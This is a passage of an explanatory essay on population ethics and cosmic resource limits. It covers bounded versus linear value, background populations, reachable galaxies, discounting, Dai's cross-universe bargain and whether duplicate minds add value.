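Suppose that v treats good and bad symmetrically, and that common-sense utopia around one star gets 60% of the way to the upper limit. Now imagine a civilisation that fills all 10^22 reachable stars and puts one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad use. The same share of $400 trillion in wealth would be about four millionths of a cent, but here it is a whole star system of bad things, which is 60% of the way to the lower limit. Under separate aggregation, the future as a whole has a value of about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it is less than half as good as the best. It does worse still if bad things count for more than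 good ones, or have no lower limit.

Joint aggregation avoids this result but has its own problem. If a million galaxies of bad things were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of good ones, the whole would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then take this future more than halfway to the best possible value. If value has no lower limit, such a view may also imply that extinction is preferable, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. But a lower limit creates other problems. In a world already near that limit, a separate view implies that any amount of further suffering is worth accepting for a small amount of good. A joint view implies that an even chance of that suffering is worth accepting for an even chance of enough good to offset the bad already there.

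Forethought concludes that only a narrow and rather implausible group of views is easygoing. However, a fussy view isn't necessarily one on which an agent always wants more resources. Under separate aggregation with a low limit, an agent can get more than half of the highest possible value from one star system, provided that nothing bad happens there. More stars add very little good and give more opportunities for things to go wrong. Suppose that v gets halfway to its limits at one star system's worth of good or bad, and that a fixed fraction ε of the agent's resources always goes to bad use. With R star systems, the value is

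V = 2^(−εR) − 2^(−(1−ε)R)

This is highest when R is about log₂(1/ε). An agent with an error rate of one in a million would want about 20 star systems, and one with an error rate of one in 10^22 would want about 73. Both would turn down more, unless they could use the extra resources to reduce their errors or to stop others from doing bad things. The goal is therefore satiable, even though the view is extremely fussy about the future.

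An agent might also be unsure which of these theories is right. In one of the essay's examples, it gives a third of its confidence to a linear view and a third to each of two bounded views. One way to combine them is to score extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 on every view. Common-sense utopia then scores almost 0 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others, or 0.53 on average. But under this method, the linear view's influence depends on how large the reachable universe is thought to be. When astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the linear view would have lost all but a billionth of its weight. Forethought finds this absurd. The methods it considers more plausible give the linear view more influence over choices among good futures, so an agent with mixed beliefs could still have a strong reason to acquire more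 resources.

### What a large background population does

The claim that a big universe makes concave views linear has a more precise form. The background population is all the beings whose existence and welfare the agent cannot affect. Say it contains B beings with an average welfare of c, and the agent can add n beings with a welfare of w each. The average then rises by

n(w − c) / (B + n)

If n is much smaller than B, the denominator is almost constant and the gain is proportional to n. An average utilitarian then ranks options by n(w − c), as does a critical-level utilitarian whose threshold is c.

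Tarsney and Thomas prove this for average utilitarianism and extend it to a wide range of other theories. They acknowledge that Carl Shulman sketched a similar argument in 2014. They show that for any two populations the agent might add, if a particular additive theory ranks one above the other, the non-additive theory does too when the background population is large enough. How large it must be can depend on the options. If the additive theory ranks the two equally, the results don't determine how the non-additive theory ranks them.

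The theories they cover, and the additive theories these come to agree with, are:

- Average utilitarianism and all variable-value views of Hurka's kind agree with critical-level utilitarianism. The threshold is the average welfare of the background.
- Theories that take total or average welfare and subtract a penalty for inequality agree with an additive theory, as long as the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution of welfare. Under the usual egalitarian assumptions, it is one that gives extra weight to the worse off.
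- Theories that rank everyone from worst off to best off, and give less weight to people higher up, agree with total utilitarianism if the weights never fall below some positive floor. This holds only when nobody the agent adds is worse off than the worst-off member of the background.

The exception Tarsney and Thomas found is a ranking theory whose weights shrink towards zero by a constant factor at each step. With a large background population, it can imply that adding one superb life, just below the best existing ones, does harm that no number of even better lives could make up for. They say this "seems crazy" to them.

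A background population can change which option an average utilitarian prefers. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can leave things as they are, raise everyone to 2, or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, an average utilitarian prefers raising everyone to 2, however many new people we could create. If there is also a background population of 10 trillion beings at zero, creating new people becomes the better option once we can create about 6.7 billion of them.

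The actual background population seems to be large. About 100 billion humans have lived, and Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20. Even if a mouse counts for much less than a human because of its shorter life and smaller brain, the mammals are still equivalent to roughly 10^13 humans.

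But the background also has to be large compared with what the agent can add. Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the 10 billion people alive now should give up to reduce the risk of extinction, if survival would lead to 10^17 future people with twice the present welfare. They assume an even chance of extinction and a background average of zero. For an average utilitarian, cutting the risk by one in 100 million is worth a sacrifice of 0.00000002 units per person if there is no background, 0.00004 with a background of 10^13, and 0.2 with a background of 10^20. A critical-level utilitarian would also give up 0.2, which is a fifth of each person's welfare.

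In the middle case, multiplying the future population by a thousand would hardly change the result, because the 10^17 future people already far outnumber the 10^13 background beings. The average view is then concave in the number of future people, even though there are a thousand times as many background beings as people alive today. If the reachable universe could hold vastly more beings than have ever lived on Earth, past animals aren't enough to make the goal linear over the whole range, and only a large population beyond our reach would be.

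An average utilitarian could avoid these results by ignoring everyone the agent can't affect. This is close to Forethought's limit on the difference that humanity makes, and it also has odd consequences. For example, two average utilitarians might decide one after the other, each ignoring anyone who dies before their own decision. The first must create either a person with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second decides, or a person with −1, who will live on. The second must create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, the second will ignore that person and create the one at 6, which makes the average 3 from the first agent's point of view. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will create three people at 5 to offset the −1, which makes the average 3.5. So the first creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person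 at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome, but neither can bring that about alone.

An agent that counts the whole background population can be manipulated instead. For example, total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy could create vast numbers of beings with almost zero welfare and send proof to average utilitarians in the Milky Way, who would then have to act like total utilitarians.

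These calculations rank gambles by expected value. In a preprint of the same paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) left open how to handle risk, because there are good reasons to think that people with non-additive theories need a different rule for gambles, and no alternative is widely accepted.

### Hubinger's argument from a multiverse

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument about the sources of value rather than money or other resources. Suppose you ultimately care about happy humans, and each extra one adds less than the last, perhaps because your utility is the logarithm of their number. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hubinger regards as settled science, reality contains an immense number of branches and therefore of happy humans, almost none of whom depend on what you do. You can therefore move only a tiny distance along your utility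 curve, and any differentiable curve is linear over a tiny distance. So your returns to happy humans in this universe should be linear.

Someone could reply that they care only about happy humans in their own universe, which Hubinger finds as strange as caring about happy humans per acre. Another reply is that similar people across the multiverse make similar decisions for similar reasons, so choosing for yourself is in effect choosing for all of them. Hubinger accepts that this is the main way the argument could fail, but doubts that these decisions are correlated strongly enough. The argument also depends on happy humans being interchangeable, which is doubtful if variety matters.

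Differentiability isn't enough to show that a theory of value behaves as a linear one. It guarantees that a curve is nearly straight over a small enough distance around each point, but that distance can vary from point to point. A change that is tiny compared with everything in existence could still be large compared with the distance over which the curve bends. The logarithm bends more gently the further out you go, but not all curves do.

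Concave and linear theories of value rank some gambles the same way. Suppose a quantum coin lands heads in half of the branches and tails in the other half, and the agent's utility depends on the sum over all branches. The agent then gets both results, so the sum is certain, and any increasing function of it, however concave, favours the option with the higher average. The shape of the curve does matter for uncertainties that affect every branch alike, such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true.

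### Two bounded functions with the same limit

To test the general claim, suppose that everyone has the same positive welfare, so that value depends only on the number of beings N. Two simple functions start with the same slope, 1/K, and approach the same limit of 1:

- f(N) = N/(N + K)
- f(N) = 1 − e^(−N/K)

If B beings exist anyway and the agent adds n more, the fraction N/(N + K) rises by

Kn / [(B + K)(B + K + n)]

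When n is small compared with B + K, this is close to Kn/(B + K)², which is proportional to n. A large background therefore makes this goal linear, as Forethought and Hubinger expect.

The exponential function rises by

e^(−B/K) × (1 − e^(−n/K))

The background appears only in the factor at the front, which multiplies every gain by the same number and so doesn't change any choice. An agent with this goal makes the same choices whether it is alone or has a trillion inhabited galaxies around it.

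Suppose each agent is offered a coin flip between 10K new beings and none. The following table gives the smallest guaranteed number of new beings, as a share of 10K, that each agent would accept instead. A linear agent would need 50%. The last column is for a third bounded function, which flattens faster than the other two because its slope is proportional to e^(−(N/K)²).

| Background population | N/(N + K) | 1 − e^(−N/K) | Slope proportional to e^(−(N/K)²) |
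|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 10K | 34.4% | 6.9% | 0.34% |
| 1,000K | 49.8% | 6.9% | 0.0035% |

The result depends on how fast the slope falls, as a fraction of itself, with each extra being, a rate economists call absolute risk aversion. For N/(N + K) the rate is 2/(N + K), which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. For the exponential function it is always 1/K. For the third function it is 2N/K², which grows with the population, so a larger background makes the agent more cautious. More generally, a large background makes a smooth concave function linear if and only if the slope at B + n, divided by the slope at B, approaches 1 for every fixed n as B grows. A capped goal fails in another way, because once the background reaches the cap, nothing the agent adds has any value.

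Whether a function becomes linear therefore doesn't depend on whether it has an upper limit. The logarithm, which has no limit, and N/(N + K), which has one, both become linear, but the exponential function has the same limit as N/(N + K) and doesn't. Intuitions about how good common-sense utopia is can help to fix K, but they are little help in deciding whether the slope should fall by a constant or a shrinking percentage when there are already a trillion civilisations.

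This may seem to contradict Tarsney and Thomas, since their theorem on variable-value views allows g to be any increasing, concave function with an upper limit, including the exponential one. The formula for a variable-value view explains why it doesn't. Adding n beings with a welfare of w to a background with an average of c changes the value by

c × [g(B + n) − g(B)] + g(B + n) × n(w − c)/(B + n)

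The first part comes from the increase in numbers and the second from the change in the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that for any g of this kind, the first part shrinks faster than 1/B as the background grows. The second part shrinks only as fast as 1/B, so it eventually dominates. It is linear in n whenever n is much smaller than B. This linearity comes from averaging, whatever the shape of g. If w equals c, the second part is zero, so the shape of g matters. The critical-level theory is then indifferent, so the theorem makes no prediction.

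For example, suppose K = 1,000, the background population is a million beings at welfare 1, and new beings have welfare 2. On a variable-value view with the exponential g, which the theorem covers, creating 2,000 new beings instead of 1,000 multiplies the gain by 1.998. If the agent instead applies the same exponential function directly to total welfare, the theorem doesn't apply, and the gain is multiplied by only 1.135.

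The exponential case also weakens Forethought's classification, which treats a limit on the value of the universe as very different from a limit on humanity's contribution and holds that only the second can make a goal satiable. With an exponential function, both limits give the same ranking of options as long as the amount the agent adds is statistically independent of the background. They can disagree when the two are dependent, as in the earlier case with 0 or 10 units elsewhere, and there the limit on the whole universe gives the sensible answer. So a theory can value the universe as a whole, respect stochastic dominance and still place little value on resources beyond a few multiples of K. Such a theory is awkward if the background is a hundred times K, because the value still to be gained anywhere is then about 4 × 10^−44 of the maximum, and the agent will care almost entirely about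 unlikely scenarios in which the universe is nearly empty.

The kind of background population also matters. Vast numbers of animals with almost zero welfare dilute an average, so they help make average and variable-value views linear. But they hardly affect a function of total welfare, because they add almost nothing to the total. Forethought's argument depends on the universe containing a great deal of positive welfare, and nobody knows whether it does.

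Uncertainty about the size of the background population can undo much of the effect, even for N/(N + K). Tarsney and Thomas show that an additive and a non-additive theory will agree about gambles if a large enough background is certain to exist. Suppose instead that an agent facing the coin flip from the table assigns a 99% probability to a background of 1,000K and a 1% probability to no background at all. Each new being adds so much more value in the empty universe that the 1% possibility largely determines the agent's choice. The agent would accept a sure share of 8.3% in place of the coin flip, compared with 49.8% if the background of 1,000K were certain.

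## Physical estimates of what can be reached, and whether they cap a welfare sum

Whether a limit on value ever affects an agent's choices depends on how much the agent could obtain. A welfare-summing agent with access to endless matter could keep adding to its total forever, but current physics implies that the matter within reach is finite. Most of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach, and more become unreachable every year.

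### How cosmic expansion limits travel

Distant galaxies are moving away from ours because the space between them is stretching. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy (an unknown form of energy that fills space) makes the stretching speed up, and in the long run all large distances double every 12 billion years. A light ray that leaves Earth today therefore has to cross ever wider gaps. If distances already doubled exactly every 12 billion years, the ray's progress, measured by where galaxies are now, would be about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on, never passing a total of 17.3 billion light years.

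With the actual mix of matter and dark energy, the limit is about 16.5 billion light years, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). The sphere inside it holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 neighbouring galaxies, so these will stay within reach, but in about 150 billion years they will be the only ones. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the limit at 14.5 billion light years, which would make the volume about a third smaller. That figure is close to the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, and Ord warns that people often mistake this distance for the limit.

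In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within range. In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and turn about half of it into solar collectors, which power the probe launchers. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself from local material. Sending two probes to each galaxy at 80% of the speed of light would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output. If the device had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

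These probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. Ord considers ships that keep restoring their speed, for example by stopping to refuel. A ship that averages half the speed of light gets half as far as light and so reaches an eighth of the volume. The table applies this rule to the estimate of 20 billion galaxies.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached by coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies reached at a constant speed (Ord's rule) |
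|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 762 million | 10 billion |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 19 billion |

At half the speed of light, the estimates differ by a factor of about 20. Coasting accounts for a factor of about eight, and most of the rest arises because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, converted stars into lives for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs:

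- The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
- A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.
- One star could therefore run 10^25 human-like minds at once, and the supercluster could run 10^38.

If each mind lives for a century, that makes 10^38 lives per century. For readers who doubt that software can be conscious, Bostrom also estimates that the supercluster would hold 10^23 biological humans at a time, with 10 billion around each star.

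Applying the same steps to the whole reachable universe, with 10^22 stars, the middle of Ord's range, gives 10^32 biological humans at a time, compared with nearly 10^10 on Earth today. If that population lasted a billion years, or ten million centuries, there would be 10^39 lives. This estimate ignores travel time and assumes that the agent gets every star. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, cites Bostrom's more cautious 2014 estimate of at least 10^35 human lives over the entire future, or 10^58 if digital people are possible.

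People currently use about 12 trillion watts of power, while the stars of the reachable universe give out about 4 × 10^46 watts, or 3 × 10^33 times as much. The population in the biological estimate would use very little of this. At today's consumption per person, ten billion people would need less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output, so that estimate is limited by places to live rather than by power.

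How much matter an agent could use is very uncertain. Ord notes that 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. But while stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light on the way in. A civilisation that learned to use this process would get far more energy from the same stars.

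### The figure of 10^120 operations

Discussions of the far future often give 10^120 as the total amount of computation that the universe allows. Two calculations give this number, but they measure different things. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates the most computation that all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have performed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a system can perform with a given amount of energy. Multiplying this maximum rate per unit of energy by the energy of the matter and the age of the universe gives about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits. The result limits only the computation performed so far.

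Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagined an observer who sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. A machine that goes more than halfway to the horizon can never get a signal back to the observer, so only an eighth of the volume is useful. The expansion of space also weakens the returning radiation, so only an eighth of the energy from that volume arrives. The observer therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

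The accelerating expansion also produces a faint radiation that keeps everything slightly above absolute zero. Processing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature, about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules at this lowest temperature. The energy collected would therefore be enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits. A century of human thought takes about 3 × 10^26 operations at Bostrom's rate, so at one bit per operation this would be enough for about 4 × 10^93 lives.

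A welfare-summing agent wouldn't have to bring anything home, because a happy life counts the same wherever someone lives it. It could run minds where the energy already is, which would avoid both losses and raise the limit by up to 64 times, to nearly 10^122. However, Ord doubts that hardware could work reliably at such low temperatures, so the practical limit may be far lower.

### Whether a finite universe makes the goal satiable

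These estimates range from 10^35 lives to more than 10^93, but all are finite. Sandberg and Manheim argue that value must therefore also be finite on any theory that ties it to the physical world. This might suggest that a welfare-summing goal is satiable, since there is some amount of welfare that the agent can never exceed.

Let M be the total resources within reach, and k the welfare that each unit of resources can produce. Then

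V(R) = kR, for R up to M

Value rises linearly with the amount of matter used and reaches its maximum, kM, only when all the available matter is in use, so the goal isn't satiable. The maximum comes from the limited supply of matter rather than from the goal, and would be higher in a larger universe.

If the universe is finite and no outcome can be worth more than kM, no gamble can have an infinite expected value. The agent therefore avoids one of the technical problems that lead people to put a limit on value. An agent that already holds nearly everything would also turn down most gambles, because it has little left to win. Before reaching that point, it would be as willing to take risks as any other linear agent.

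R could instead stand for the resources an agent *starts* with. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, an agent that controls the Sun's output for six hours can launch probes at every galaxy within range, and a second star would hardly increase what it eventually gets. Its returns to starting resources would then fall sharply after the first solar system, even though its returns to the resources it ends up with are linear. This assumes that nobody else reaches those galaxies first. If rivals are launching probes too, an agent with more energy can send faster ones and claim more galaxies, so starting with more resources helps.

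### Time and the cost of delay

Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume an agent can control grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces this. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that at 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years, by which time a civilisation could barely have crossed the Milky Way. Under cubic growth, the annual growth rate t years after expansion begins is 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.003% after 100,000 years.

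Over billions of years, cosmic expansion reduces growth further, until there is nothing new to reach. An agent that started now and travelled at a constant speed would get to half of its reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% within 100 billion.

A civilisation that starts expanding later can reach less. Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass out of reach each year. Bostrom estimates that about 10^29 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, or more than 10^13 if all of them must be biological. This seems to give a utilitarian an overwhelming reason to hurry.

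Bostrom instead concludes that a slightly safer start is better for a linear agent than a much earlier one, because delay loses only a tiny share of the total. Three galaxies a year is about one part in five billion of what is reachable, so a delay of a million years loses about 0.02%, and it takes around 50 million years to lose 1%. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures suggest about 50 million years if success is otherwise nearly certain.

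This patience depends on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares only about people alive today has no reason to value galaxies settled after those people have died. Bostrom concludes that such a person should weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that everyone alive today dies of old age first, and so has more reason to favour speed.

An agent may also have a reason to acquire resources quickly but delay using them, because processing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe. In 500 billion years, the background radiation will be about a trillion times colder than now, so if temperature is the only constraint, the same energy would support a trillion times as much computation. Other physicists have questioned whether waiting brings this benefit. If it does, an agent might leave vast stores unused for hundreds of billions of years and still want more, so idle resources would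 not be a sign that it had enough.

### Whether an agent that discounts would stop expanding

An agent that discounts future welfare at a constant annual rate may find it worthwhile to launch probes even in the far future, because it discounts the resources a probe uses as well as the benefit. Whether a launch is worthwhile when the time comes depends on how long the agent must wait between using the resources and getting the benefit. Bostrom has discussed elsewhere the argument that such an agent would eventually stop expanding, since discounting soon outpaces cubic growth and makes distant conquests worth almost nothing from today's point of view.

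Suppose a launch costs c units of welfare and gains a star that yields b units a year from the moment the probe arrives, T years later. With a discount rate of δ, the launch is worthwhile if

(b/δ) × e^(−δT) > c

so the longest acceptable journey is

T = ln(b/(δc)) / δ

Launching a pair of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes at half the speed of light takes about 2 × 10^21 joules. Collectors around a star like the Sun would gather about 4 × 10^33 joules a year. If welfare is proportional to energy, b/c is about 2 × 10^12. At a discount rate of 3%, T is then about 1,060 years, so the agent would launch probes at stars up to about 530 light years away.

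The agent wouldn't stop there, though. Once it has settled a star 500 light years from Earth, the next one is only a few light years further on. It would benefit from that launch within a few years of using the resources for it, so the launch is as worthwhile as the first one was. The agent can cross the whole galaxy this way, even though it would never have sent a probe straight from Earth to the far side.

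The agent stops expanding when the next gap is too wide. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, and the journey would take five million years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the longest journey the agent would accept is only about 1,900 years, even to reach 100 billion stars instead of one. It would therefore stay in the Milky Way unless stray stars between the galaxies let it cross in shorter trips. Travelling directly to Andromeda would be worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate were below about 0.0013% a year.

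Discounting can therefore limit how far an agent expands, but the limit depends on the spacing of galaxies. The agent would still want everything on its own side of the gap between them. A goal that gives every life the same weight whenever it occurs has no such limit.

### Dai's bargain between possible universes

A finite universe might also affect how much weight a linear goal should get against other goals. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, starts from Bostrom and Ord's "moral parliament", a model for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the delegates can trade votes. Dai imagines them trading across possible universes that allow different amounts of computation.

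For example, suppose an agent divides its confidence equally between a linear theory and a theory on which only people alive today matter. It doesn't yet know whether the universe is small or a billion times larger, and thinks the two equally likely. The agent assigns each theory half of its budget. On the theory about present people, 1% of the budget is worth one unit in either universe. On the linear theory, 1% spent on the long-term future is worth one unit in the small universe and a billion in the large one.

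The linear delegates could offer to give up their whole 50% if the universe turns out to be small, in return for an extra 10% if it turns out to be large. The other side would gain 50 units in a small universe and lose 10 in a large one, for an expected gain of 20. The linear side would lose 50 units in a small universe and gain ten billion in a large one, for an expected gain of almost five billion. Both sides should therefore accept. If the agent then learns that it lives in the small universe, the linear side has to give up its share, and the agent should spend its whole budget on present people. Dai suggests that our universe may be small in this sense, because other possible universes would allow far more computation.

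Nobody made this deal before learning about cosmology. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai suggests that if a total utilitarian should have made it, it would be rational to act as if they had, but grants that a total utilitarian may reject this for various reasons. The most obvious reason is that keeping the deal now brings no benefit in any universe the agent can affect. To keep it anyway, the agent needs a decision theory under which it should follow the policy that would have been best before it learned the facts. Sandberg and Manheim discuss a wider family of theories that let agents take account of places they can't causally affect. They find it "a bit perverse" to base ethics on such theories, since people usually defend them by pointing to their good consequences.

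The outcome also depends on which universes the delegates thought possible. If most of the alternatives were smaller than ours, ours would be the large universe in the example, and the linear theory should get extra influence here. Dai's conclusion holds only if the delegates, judging in advance, saw a substantial chance that the universe would be far larger than it seems to be.

If the bargain is binding, it can make a linear agent act as though it cared little about the galaxies within reach. But the agent gives them up only because it would value having even more resources elsewhere. Dai's later post describes a similar reaction, disappointment that our universe isn't larger, and looks for sources of value that could far exceed all the worthwhile lives the universe has room for.

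### Unknown physics and infinite universes

The limit on travel depends on how dark energy behaves. Cosmologists describe this with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. In the standard model w is exactly −1, and Ord reports that measurements put it within about 10% of that. For any value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so even a patient agent would have to act before then.

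If w were above −1/3, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies an agent could reach. The agent might still get only finite resources from them, because most matter may have decayed before it arrived and other civilisations would probably have claimed some of the space. Ord allows that in that case an agent might be able to perform infinite computation with a finite supply of energy by working ever more slowly as the universe cools. Krauss and Starkman's earlier *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, however, concludes that eternal life is implausible in any universe, though it mentions possible loopholes such as moving information into newly formed "baby universes".

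The universe may also be infinite beyond the part we can reach. If it contains infinitely many happy beings, total welfare is infinite whatever the agent does, and the agent can't use the sum W to rank its options. Bostrom set this possibility aside in a note. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a decision depends only on the difference it makes, which is finite as long as the agent can affect only a finite region. For a welfare-summing agent that compares differences in this way, value again rises linearly with resources.

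Agents can't be certain about physics, however, and a linear goal gives even unlikely possibilities a lot of weight. Suppose an agent has filled the entire reachable universe and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that some undiscovered physics would give it access to a trillion times as much. The expected value of that chance is a thousand times the value of everything it has. If finding out required staking all its resources on an experiment, it would do so. Any positive probability of infinite value would make the expected value infinite and outweigh every finite consideration. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge the problem and suggest that an agent might reasonably refuse to be risk-neutral about a gamble it can't hedge or repeat.

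## Thought experiments on whether a duplicate mind adds value

If software can be conscious, the most resource-efficient way to fill the reachable universe with happy minds is probably to make one and copy it. The replication argument rests on the assumption that every copy adds as much value as the original, even when they all have exactly the same experiences. Some philosophers deny this. If they are right, a welfare-summing agent that only made such copies would gain nothing after the first mind.

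### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in the same physical state, down to the individual atoms. Either brain alone would produce a conscious experience. Duplication is the view that the two brains produce two experiences, which feel exactly alike. Unification is the view that they produce only one. Neither view settles how many persons there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

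Bostrom defends Duplication with a thought experiment in which somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. He finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere.

If the universe is infinite, which it may well be, such copies almost certainly exist. Random processes have a tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so with infinitely many galaxies, every possible human experience occurs somewhere whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure. Duplication avoids this, because a new pain is an additional one even if infinitely many like it already exist.

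Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone who measures it sees 2.7, and a few people with faulty instruments see 3.1. Seeing 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7 because people see that value far more often when it is correct. But in an infinite universe both observations occur, and Unification counts each possible experience only once, so mistaken observations would be as common as correct ones.

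There are still arguments for Unification. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) notes that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, facts about the hardware shouldn't matter, including how many times it runs the process. It's also hard to say what counts as running it twice. Some computers perform every calculation twice for reliability. Under Duplication, such a computer, if conscious, would apparently contain two observers. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) questions why an engineer's choice should create a second observer.

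### Partly duplicated minds

Bostrom considers a similar puzzle about a conscious computer made of copper wires. First, someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire. They then insert a thin insulating sheet along the plane, splitting each wire into two, and move the two halves of the computer apart. There is one stream of experience at the start and, given Duplication, two at the end. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and neither should moving apart two systems that already work independently. So the second stream must begin when the insulation goes in, after which either half could respond to a different input without affecting the other.

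The insulation could also go in gradually. If it covers one component at a time and the wires rejoin after each one, no insulated part is complex enough to be conscious. As the insulated stretches get longer, fragments of the experience begin to exist twice.

Bostrom considers a computer whose logic gates each give the right output 99% of the time. If, by luck, no gate makes a mistake during a whole run, the computer has presumably run the program. If the gates produced pure noise, it wouldn't have, even if every output happened to be right. Bostrom sees no plausible place for a sharp line between these cases, and concludes that the quantity of experience varies smoothly, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. That mind's experience would feel no different, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one of two people with the same pain recovers.

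Under Duplication, the number of minds depends on engineering details. Inserting the insulation doubles the experience without using more copper, so an agent that sums welfare should slice its wires as thinly as it can while keeping them reliable. This increases the welfare it gets from each unit of resources, but total welfare still grows linearly with resources.

### Whether a second identical experience is worth as much

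Someone can accept that there are two experiences and still doubt that the second is worth as much as the first. Kent imagines Alice, a 21-year-old dying of a disease that has spared her brain. We can scan it and let her live out a good life in software, sealed off from the rest of the world. We could run exactly the same life N times, or scan N different patients and run each life once. Kent uses "replication futility" for the view that the repeats add nothing, and "replication inferiority" for the view that they add less than new lives would. People can believe in replication futility for a factual reason (there is only one experience) or a moral one (there are many, but repeating them is pointless).

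Kent finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less good than one with a billion different people. Additional goods usually lose value because people tire of them, which is why an eleventh orange is worth less than the first. This doesn't apply to the Alices, since nobody outside meets any of them and no Alice remembers the others. Fairness may explain part of Kent's intuition, because Alice gets every life and the other patients get none. Fairness is a reason to choose different people, but it doesn't show that a second Alice is worth less than the first if nobody else can benefit.

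Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, argues for valuing variety. It compares a world of very good and very different lives with an equally large world that contains only copies of the best of them. Most theories of population ethics imply that the world of copies is better. The reason is that raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would benefit nearly everybody and harm nobody. The result would have the same number of lives at the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so a theory based only on welfare levels must rank those two equally.

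MacAskill's main argument against this verdict comes from choices within a single life. Offered an extremely long life, most people would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the single best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Copies also seem less valuable in other areas. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the thousandth time is less of an achievement than reaching it first.

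The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. *The reified referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. If these experiences are equally good, neither person has any reason to prefer the first world. But the post acknowledges that nobody in a sealed room experiences inequality either, and many people think it better for both to have a welfare of 6 than for one to have 2 and the other 10. It also acknowledges that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare.

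In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill replies to Thornley that utilitarians already treat the boundaries between people as morally unimportant, so what is true within a life should also be true across lives. This argument is weaker than it looks, because variety within a life goes to someone who wants it, and there may be no such person when the variety is spread across lives sealed off from one another.

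Suffering is a more serious problem for the view, which faces the same dilemma as other theories that limit value. If it also discounts repeated bad experiences, more torture of a kind that is already common does hardly any harm. If it doesn't, some tiny risks of enormous suffering outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill considers highly negative worlds the strongest argument against the view.

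Ben Bramble makes the stronger claim that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's lifetime welfare, because they bring nothing qualitatively new. This claim is part of his version of hedonism, and it helps to explain why a very long life of simple bodily pleasures doesn't seem better than an ordinary human one. Bramble (2016) defends hedonism partly on the ground that something can benefit a being only by affecting what her experiences are like.

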